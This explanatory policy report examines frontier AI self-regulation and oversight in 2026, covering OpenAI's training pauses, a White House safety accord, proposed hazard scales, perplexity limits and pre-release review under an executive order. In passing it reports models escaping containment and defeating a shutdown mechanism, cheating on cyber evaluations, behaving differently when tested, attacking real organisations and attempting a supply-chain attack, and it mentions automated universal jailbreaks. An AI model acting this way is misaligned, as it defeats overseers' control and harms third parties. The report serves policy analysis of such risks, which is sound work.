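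These assessments relied heavily on what companies disclosed, so a company that guarded its weights well but didn't explain how, for example, could still score low. Disclosure also led to a dispute. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation for the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking a pledge made at an AI summit in Seoul, but Google said it was keeping its commitments.

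Both assessments predate the incidents of 2026. In September, 20 organisations wrote to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers could meaningfully tell whether companies were following "even their own commitments to security and safety". The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) (2026), advocates binding rules and offers no new measurements. But the difficulty it describes is real. Even a company that keeps its promises cannot easily prove it, so a responsible developer has a reason to want an outside check.

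### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training twice in 2026. It announced the first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and also put its largest training run on hold. Reinforcement learning is the phase of training in which models attempt tasks and learn from their scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting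 worrying behaviour. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems.

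The second pause came about a month after the first announcement. On 20 September an OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment and its shutdown mechanism failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

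During the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write them for nuclear plants. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make a model harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor.

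The pauses are good evidence that a developer will sometimes make a large sacrifice for safety, which one would not expect from the simple economic argument, but they are weaker evidence that self-regulation works. The first came after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and the safeguards that followed did not prevent the September escape. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to restart.

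OpenAI now asks Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and supports California bills on independent assessments. This fits the economic argument, because a rule that binds every developer removes the disadvantage of being the only one to wait.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September 2026 he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The executives were Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the commitments into law might eventually make sense, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super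 Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to work on AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models.

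The leaders of Trump's AI task force warned developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Emil Michael, a vice chair, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about hacks and jailbreaks. But the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Trump's AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026).

The accord had four commitments and no dates. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed the dates below, as reported in Stan's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026). (The White House statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Musk runs both.)

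| Commitment in the accord | What the companies will do, and when | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls to monitor models' abilities and behaviour, and to stop them from hacking | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | How strict the minimum standards will be |
| An internal team to check that the controls work | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a release |
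| An independent auditor or evaluator to assess the controls | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | When the auditor must finish |
| An independent committee of the board to oversee all this | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | What happens if the committee doesn't meet |

The accord includes no penalty for a company that misses these dates. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", arguing that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. Amodei called it "a start". Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions unanswered. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

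The accord helps most with competitive pressure. All six signatories have promised to hire an auditor, so none falls behind the others by doing so, but Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord does less about developers knowing more than outsiders, because the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board and the companies have not promised to publish the results. It does not address who would pay for a catastrophe.

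The FTC's power to act against deceptive companies might provide a weak penalty. A signatory that falsely claimed to have passed an audit would risk legal action, but one that openly missed a deadline would probably not be deceiving anyone.

### What employees can tell outsiders

Internal teams and external auditors can do their jobs only if staff speak to them frankly. On 9 October, ten days after the signing, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

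The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. He said that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised. A company has legitimate secrets, including security details that would help a thief. But the researchers' fear is plausible even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. An agreement with an auditor could reduce that uncertainty by listing what staff may disclose and protecting those who keep to the list.

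On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

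Such reporting suggests that some of the best-informed people doubt their employers' safeguards, but it cannot show what share of employees hold these views, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic, however, said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

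## What would a safety standard for a frontier model contain?

Employees who doubt that a model can be released safely may just be using a different definition of "safely" from their company's. A safety standard would give both sides the same definition. The invented standard for Halden's model Wren had a threshold (10 points of extra help with a toxic agent) and a safeguard (refusing 99 dangerous requests in 100). A usable standard must also specify which models it covers, which hazards it includes, how testers measure them, which safeguards each level of danger requires, and who updates the numbers.

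### Which models should it cover?

Many rules start from the amount of computation a developer uses in training. The developer can estimate it before training begins. For the first phase of training, in which the model learns to predict text, engineers use the approximation

C = 6ND

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, and D is the number of word fragments, called tokens, in the training data. N is the number of active parameters, the weights the model uses for any one token, since many large models use only some of their weights at a time. To predict a token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per active weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per active weight, for a total of about six for each token.

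Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, so it would cover this one. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, starts at 10²⁶, about four times what this model used. Halving both the model's size and its training data would reduce the total to 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below both thresholds.

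The formula leaves out later training, which can improve a model greatly. California counts that computation too, but an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add much more or less ability than one spent on predicting text. Outsiders can also train a model further. Under European Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on its provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

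Longer reasoning makes a model more capable after training has finished. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses about a hundred times as much computation as one that writes 1,000 and often gives a better answer, but the computation used to train it stays the same.

More efficient methods also make the threshold less effective over time. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations now would take 7.5 × 10²⁴ in two years. An equally dangerous model would then fall below the EU's threshold. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who attributes a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to such efficiency gains.

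Training computation is therefore more useful for deciding which models to test than for judging whether they are dangerous. EU law allows for this, since a developer can argue that its large model is harmless and the Commission can add a smaller model to the list. Similarly, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that doesn't depend on computation alone. The rule would require stricter evidence for safety claims in papers at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. It would cover models above the legal thresholds, and also any paper that reports testing a smaller model for abilities such as cyberattack or self-replication. The second condition stops developers from avoiding the rule with a small but dangerous model, but it would work badly in a law because a developer could escape the duty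 by not running the tests.

A threshold based on the developer's size mainly reflects who can afford to comply. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, had thresholds for both training compute and developer size. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have had to publish transparency reports and report incidents. But according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill required a yearly independent audit only of developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. This would have spared start-ups an expensive audit, but it would also have exempted a company that had spent $900 million, even if its model were more dangerous than an audited company's.

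A capability threshold is based on the danger itself, as the US government's classified threshold for cyber capabilities is meant to be. Its weakness is that the result depends on the testers' skill. It makes sense to use a computation threshold to decide which models developers must test, and a capability threshold to decide which safeguards those models need.

### How would testers measure a hazard?

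Most proposals list the same few hazards: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control. Specifying the tests is harder. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a developer who reports that a model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in a benchmark. To check this, an outsider needs the prompts, the exact version of the model and the rules for deciding what counts as a refusal.

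Test results also depend on the number of attempts. If each attempt gets past the safeguards 6% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 46%. A developer could truthfully report either figure for the same model. A standard therefore has to specify how many attempts the testers make, how skilled they are, which tools the model gets and how long the test lasts, or comparisons between models will mean little. Chouldechova and colleagues, cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues, found that measurement choices often explain differences in reported attack success better than attack quality does.

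Even a carefully specified test can mislead if the model recognises it and behaves better than usual. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder, and that models now change their behaviour when they detect a test.

Outsiders could find more of these errors if developers published their methods, but publishing a full set of questions about making a virus might help an attacker. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure. Developers would publish everything if that is safe. If it isn't, they would show the material confidentially to approved reviewers. If that is also too risky, they may describe the result but may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

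That last rule would be valuable in a safety standard because it gives a developer a reason to let somebody check its claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues use Claude Mythos Preview to show how far current practice falls short. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside organisations evaluated the model. But Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk assessment, and outsiders still cannot reproduce its main safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the most cooperative disclosure currently observable.

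### Matching safeguards to the danger

The unsigned November 2026 proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would have federal agencies publish a common hazard scale within six months. NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define levels of danger for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would test the levels against real incidents and list the safeguards each level requires. Federal examiners working inside the companies would check those safeguards.

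The proposal borrows from two scales. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into three hazard categories by whether an accident could do serious harm beyond the site, elsewhere on the site or only close by. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention describes four biosafety levels for laboratories. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. Level 3 is for germs such as the one that causes tuberculosis, which spreads through the air, so the laboratory must draw air inwards. At level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or handle samples inside sealed cabinets.

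The proposal leaves the AI levels for the agencies to write. An invented scale for cyberattacks might look like this:

| Level | What can the model do in tests? | Safeguards during development | Safeguards on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain known attacks | Ordinary company security | Ordinary account rules |
| 2 | Find new faults that a specialist could exploit | Few staff can copy the weights | Refusals, and monitoring for misuse |
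| 3 | Complete an attack on a weakly defended practice network | Sealed test networks with live monitoring | Attack-related help for vetted customers only, and no open weights |
| 4 | Reliably break into a well-defended practice network | Outside examiners on site and a tested shutdown system | No general release until defenders have had time to prepare |

AISI's results from spring 2026 would probably have put Mythos Preview at level 3, because it completed some simulated attacks but could not reliably attack hardened networks. The same model could be at level 1 for another hazard, so each hazard needs its own scale. The column on development is a response to the year's escapes.

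A shared scale would also be useful outside government. An insurer could charge more for a level 3 model, and a court could ask whether a developer had used the safeguards for its level. The proposal argues that courts face more uncertainty about liability without such standards.

The comparison with plutonium and viruses has limits. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and a gram of it will be as dangerous next year as it is now, but a model can become more dangerous when somebody connects it to a new tool, or less dangerous when hospitals fix security flaws in their networks.

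Six months also looks optimistic. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that an earlier framework's most important requirements relied on test methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that did not yet exist, and expected these to take years to develop. Agencies could probably write a rough cyber scale in six months, since AISI and others already run suitable tests, but a scale for loss of control would need much more research.

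### The EU's Code of Practice

The most detailed official text so far is the safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers of the most advanced models can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, or they can choose another way of complying, as Meta did when it refused to sign.

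The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks. Three match the hazard scale's list, and the fourth is harmful manipulation, which means using a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. For each risk, the developer defines tiers by what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. It then states which tiers it considers acceptable and leaves a safety margin for errors in testing. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model.

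The developer must also run lighter tests at set points during training, protect the weights from outside thieves and disloyal staff, and give the EU's AI Office a report on the model. It must use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. After a serious incident, the developer must file a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

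The reporting deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so they do little about attacks that nobody notices. A larger weakness is that each developer writes its own tiers. One company could treat a 10-point uplift in making a toxic agent as unacceptable while another allowed 20, and both could be following the code's procedure. This freedom was reasonable in 2025, when nobody could defend one number for every model, and it lets developers adopt better tests without waiting for the Commission. But unlike the proposed American hazard scale, which would standardise the decision itself, the code mostly standardises how a company reaches its decision.

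### Should a standard limit capability itself?

The safeguards so far all assume that developers will keep building stronger models. In November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers also agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, pausing at each limit until safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

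Such a limit needs a measure, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first phase of training. For each token in a text the model has not seen, testers record the probability p that the model gave to the correct token. The average of −ln p is the loss, which is lower for better models, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, the same uncertainty as in a coin toss.

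OpenAI measures its models' loss on private computer code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not go past it until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

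One advantage of loss is that a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It also reflects efficiency gains that a count of operations misses, and it gave outsiders an early warning. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one. Some of the change may come from how OpenAI measured loss, a possibility raised by the philosopher Toby Ord. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

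Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it ignores reinforcement learning. The figures below are from his post, as reported by The Rupture Brief and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The index is Anthropic's own measure of overall capability.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
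|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but is well behind o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length. Mowshowitz finds the same pattern over a longer period. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, though they were released nearly three years apart. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed almost all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

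In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models, he found that capability among models with the same perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range from 35% to 75%. If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. That may be enough to make a limit worthwhile, but it would not stop progress.

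Kaplan also argues that developers could manipulate the number by changing their training or the format of the test. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable. Third, Kaplan worries that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". That seems plausible, since rewarding a high score can also reward cheating, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to get away with dishonest answers.

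Losses are also hard to compare between companies, though much of the problem is fixable. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their average losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75. Dividing by the number of characters instead removes the difference. But each company also tests on its own private code, so a fair comparison needs a common test set that an independent body keeps secret.

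Kaplan's objections apply mainly to using perplexity alone, and Pachocki proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan wants several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also suggests placing evaluators inside the companies. OpenAI's two essays name no outside verifier, as The Rupture Brief points out, so each company would decide whether it had reached the limit.

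Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) would give that power to governments. It calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and for legal limits on AI that does AI research by itself. The limits would tighten as systems became more capable and needed less human direction, but people could still use AI in research they direct. Microsoft's main concern is AI that builds successively better AI without meaningful human oversight.

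For other dangerous abilities, Microsoft wants laws that authorise a series of responses in advance. A government would start by demanding information, tests and safeguards, and could escalate to restricting access to computing power or taking stronger public control. Microsoft asks for an "evidence-based conversation" about which abilities should be off-limits, but doesn't list any to ban. It also wants an externally controlled "safety brake" that can pause or shut down high-risk systems.

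Microsoft's support for limits on its own industry is notable, though as a large company it could, like Anthropic, bear such limits more easily than a small rival. The proposal also has to define when AI is doing research "by itself". If a model designs 95 of 100 experiments and an engineer approves each in ten seconds, the engineer is formally in charge but contributes very little. A workable limit would need to specify what the person must understand and be able to stop.

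### Who should write the standard, and how often?

A government can use classified knowledge of weapons and can make its standard binding. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wants the federal government to develop standards in repeated cycles with industry and independent experts. Government examiners would check compliance at first. Private verifiers would join them only once the market for verification was strong enough to resist control by the companies being checked. This plan would be difficult to carry out because CAISI is small and depends on voluntary agreements.

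Formal standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), work by agreement among national delegations, which makes their standards widely acceptable and lets a company use the same one in many countries. In 2023 ISO and its partner for electrical standards published ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage AI but doesn't limit how much help a model may give with a pathogen. ISO standards usually take about three years to write, so these bodies are better suited to slow-changing matters, such as record-keeping and auditors' qualifications, than to danger thresholds.

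In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit funded by the American stockbrokers it regulates and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes the plan. The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier, write the tests, and work with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests that concern national security. Developers would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release and work with the body to fix any problems.

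Such a body could pay engineers more than a government office can, and could change its tests faster. But a voluntary version would lack the power that makes FINRA effective. Federal law requires most stockbrokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and FINRA can expel them. Even with that power, FINRA makes mistakes. In 2009 a committee of its own board found that its examiners had missed warnings about Allen Stanford's fraud, which cost investors about $7 billion.

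It seems best for the government to set the hazard levels and the consequences, because these are judgements about how much danger the public should accept. A technical body could write and update the tests, with the government able to overrule it. Microsoft similarly asks governments to build on industry's practices while keeping authority over requirements and consequential decisions.

The standard will need frequent revision. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would let CAISI hold companies to limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the loss of OpenAI's models kept falling at its 2026 rate, it would drop by about 0.23 in that time, as much as it did between GPT-3.5 and the first models that solved open mathematical problems. The decline may well slow, but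 thresholds should be in an annex that an agency can change quickly, rather than in the law itself.

A fixed yearly revision could still be too slow. A cyber standard written in April 2026 might have set its highest threshold at a practice network that no model had completed. Mythos Preview completed one about a month later. A better rule would require a revision whenever a model passes the hardest test or a serious incident reveals a danger that the tests missed.

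## How does a review before release work?

A standard does little good if the developer alone runs the tests and grades the results. The main American arrangement for pre-release review is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It covers only cyber capabilities, and participation is voluntary for developers.

Suppose Halden, the invented developer from the earlier example, has trained a new model, Heron, that is very good at finding faults in software. Halden's engineers began using Heron on 1 October. The company plans to give it to selected customers on 1 March and to sell it to everyone from May.

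### Notice

Halden has to start the process. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can, but does not have to, ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model, meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. In late June the White House was still urging Meta to join the voluntary reviews that OpenAI, Google and others had accepted, according to Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three possible gaps in the order: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, and the review might be too short to find the risks.

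The threshold is classified, so even a willing developer cannot look it up. Halden has to guess whether Heron is close enough to the threshold to be worth mentioning. Agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but that helps a company whose earlier models they have assessed much more than it helps a newcomer. The safest course for Halden is to ask about every model that is clearly better at hacking than its last one.

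### Designation

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build the classified benchmarks and set the threshold. The NSA spies on foreign communications and helps protect military networks, while CISA helps defend civilian ones. The NSA's director makes the final determination after consulting CISA and White House officials. The government also had to design a voluntary framework for the reviews, which it finished in August but had not published by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

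Keeping the benchmarks secret makes sense because they have to stay out of training data, like DualChem's private questions, and publishing them might show foreign governments which attacks American agencies fear most. But secrecy also means that outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it consistently to rival companies. The benchmarks also measure only cyber skill, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological virus would not be covered.

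In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmarks are flawed, no outside expert is in a position to notice. The Treasury and CISA help build the benchmarks, but all three belong to the same administration. The NSA also has a stake in which models defenders get early, because it uses software flaws to break into foreign networks.

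Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes these as institutions that depend on federal support but are run by contractors. Liu's examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and suitable staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for income. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, where independent assessors check cloud services before agencies authorise them.

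Outside assessment would help with technical mistakes, because a team could run the benchmarks on several models whose abilities experts already know and check whether the threshold separates them properly. It would help less with political pressure. The centres may be independent of Halden, but the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would choose them, and many depend on it for funding.

### Access

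If Heron is a covered frontier model, Halden can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". Partners are due to receive it on 1 March, so the government's access would begin on 30 January at the earliest. Thirty days is a maximum, so Halden could offer only ten. The order also sets no minimum time between the partners' access and general release.

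The reviewers need two versions of Heron. One should have its safeguards off, because a refusal can hide what the model is able to do. The other should be the version that Halden will sell, so that the reviewers can test how well its safeguards work. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. The reviewers also need enough computing power to run long tests, and someone at Halden to answer questions about how the company trained the model.

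Halden risks theft by handing all this over. The order provides for confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against disloyal insiders, but the Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive details about many models together in federal systems could attract attackers.

### Tests

A review of a model's cyber abilities might begin with written questions and end with the model trying to take over a practice network. The result depends partly on how much computation the testers let the model use. Britain's AI Security Institute found that standard tests limit this computation, and that raising the limit changes both the measured ability and how fast frontier models appear to improve. A criminal with a stolen credit card may be able to use more computation than a government office with a fixed budget, so reviewers should report the limit along with the score.

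Models also cheat on tests. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If Heron finds the answer in a file that the testers forgot to hide, it may get full marks for a break-in that it could not carry out, so a person or another AI model has to read through what it did. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

The tests can hurt people. In August, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. A later AISI analysis examined why one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install).

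The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI could resume most of its evaluations around 1 October, after tightening controls on internet access, monitoring tests as they ran and redesigning some of them. The pause lasted at least about four weeks. A government that had to stop for that long during a 30-day review of Heron would have almost no time left.

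### What can a test result prove?

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose reviewers test 200 models and 10 are dangerous. The test catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 19 of the 190 safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 171 | 173 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Only 8 of the 27 flagged models are dangerous, or about 30%, although the test catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. In general, if a share p of models is dangerous, the test catches a share s of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones, the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is

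sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Here that is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 0.30.

The flag is still useful, because it raises the probability of danger from 5% to 30%. At 30%, it makes more sense to test the model again than to ban it outright. Suppose a second test is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first. On average it would flag 6.4 of the 8 dangerous models and 1.9 of the 19 safe ones, so about 77% of the models that failed both tests would be dangerous. But banning only those models would let 3.6 dangerous ones through instead of 2. A regulator has to decide which mistake is worse, and for a model that might help somebody start an epidemic, a false alarm usually does much less harm than a missed danger.

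A pass is quite reassuring in this example, since only 2 of the 173 models that passed are dangerous, about 1%. But this depends on dangerous models being rare. If 100 of the 200 were dangerous, the same test would pass 20 of them along with 90 safe models, so 18% of the models that passed would be dangerous. A pass on an unchanged test therefore means less as models become more capable.

Real reviewers don't know how many of the models they cleared were dangerous unless something goes wrong later. They can estimate how much a test misses by running it on models whose abilities they already know, or by having a second team spend ten times as long on a few of the models that passed. They don't need statistics for some results. For example, if Heron takes over a well-defended practice network without help, they know it has that ability.

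### Findings, changes and the decision

If the government's testers find that Heron can take over a practice hospital network, and that its safeguards fail when a user presents the attack as a training exercise, they have to give Halden enough detail to reproduce both results. Halden can then train the model to refuse such requests, block them with a separate filter, or limit Heron to customers whose identity it has checked.

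The repair can easily be too narrow. If Halden trains Heron on the exact requests that the testers used, those requests will fail while similar ones still work. The testers should withhold some requests from Halden and try them on the repaired model. This takes time, and the order has no procedure for extending the 30 days. A serious finding on day 25 leaves five days for Halden to retrain Heron and for the government to check it.

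Halden decides whether to release Heron. Under section 3(c), nothing in that section of the order authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Halden could receive a bad report on Heron and still release it on 1 March, and the order contains no penalty for doing so. But section 3(c) applies only to that section of the order, so it doesn't guarantee that the government will never stop a release. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and section 5 leaves intact whatever powers agencies already have under other laws.

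The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together, to give defenders a head start. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. But it sets no criteria for choosing partners and creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A security company left off the list could not find out why, even if its rival was on it. Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria based on what an organisation does. That seems an easy improvement, because the criteria need not reveal anything about the classified benchmarks.

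### Monitoring after release

The review process in the order ends when partners get the model, but the model keeps changing. Halden may update Heron every month, and its customers will connect it to tools that the testers never saw. Attackers also improve, so a safeguard that held during the review may fail months later. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. The technique worked against the best-defended systems.

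To notice this, somebody has to retest important new versions and collect reports of misuse. The developer sees most of the evidence, but victims and security firms may notice an attack first. The order's Treasury-led clearinghouse helps coordinate patches for software vulnerabilities that models find, but nobody has asked it to monitor the models themselves.

### CAISI and AISI compared

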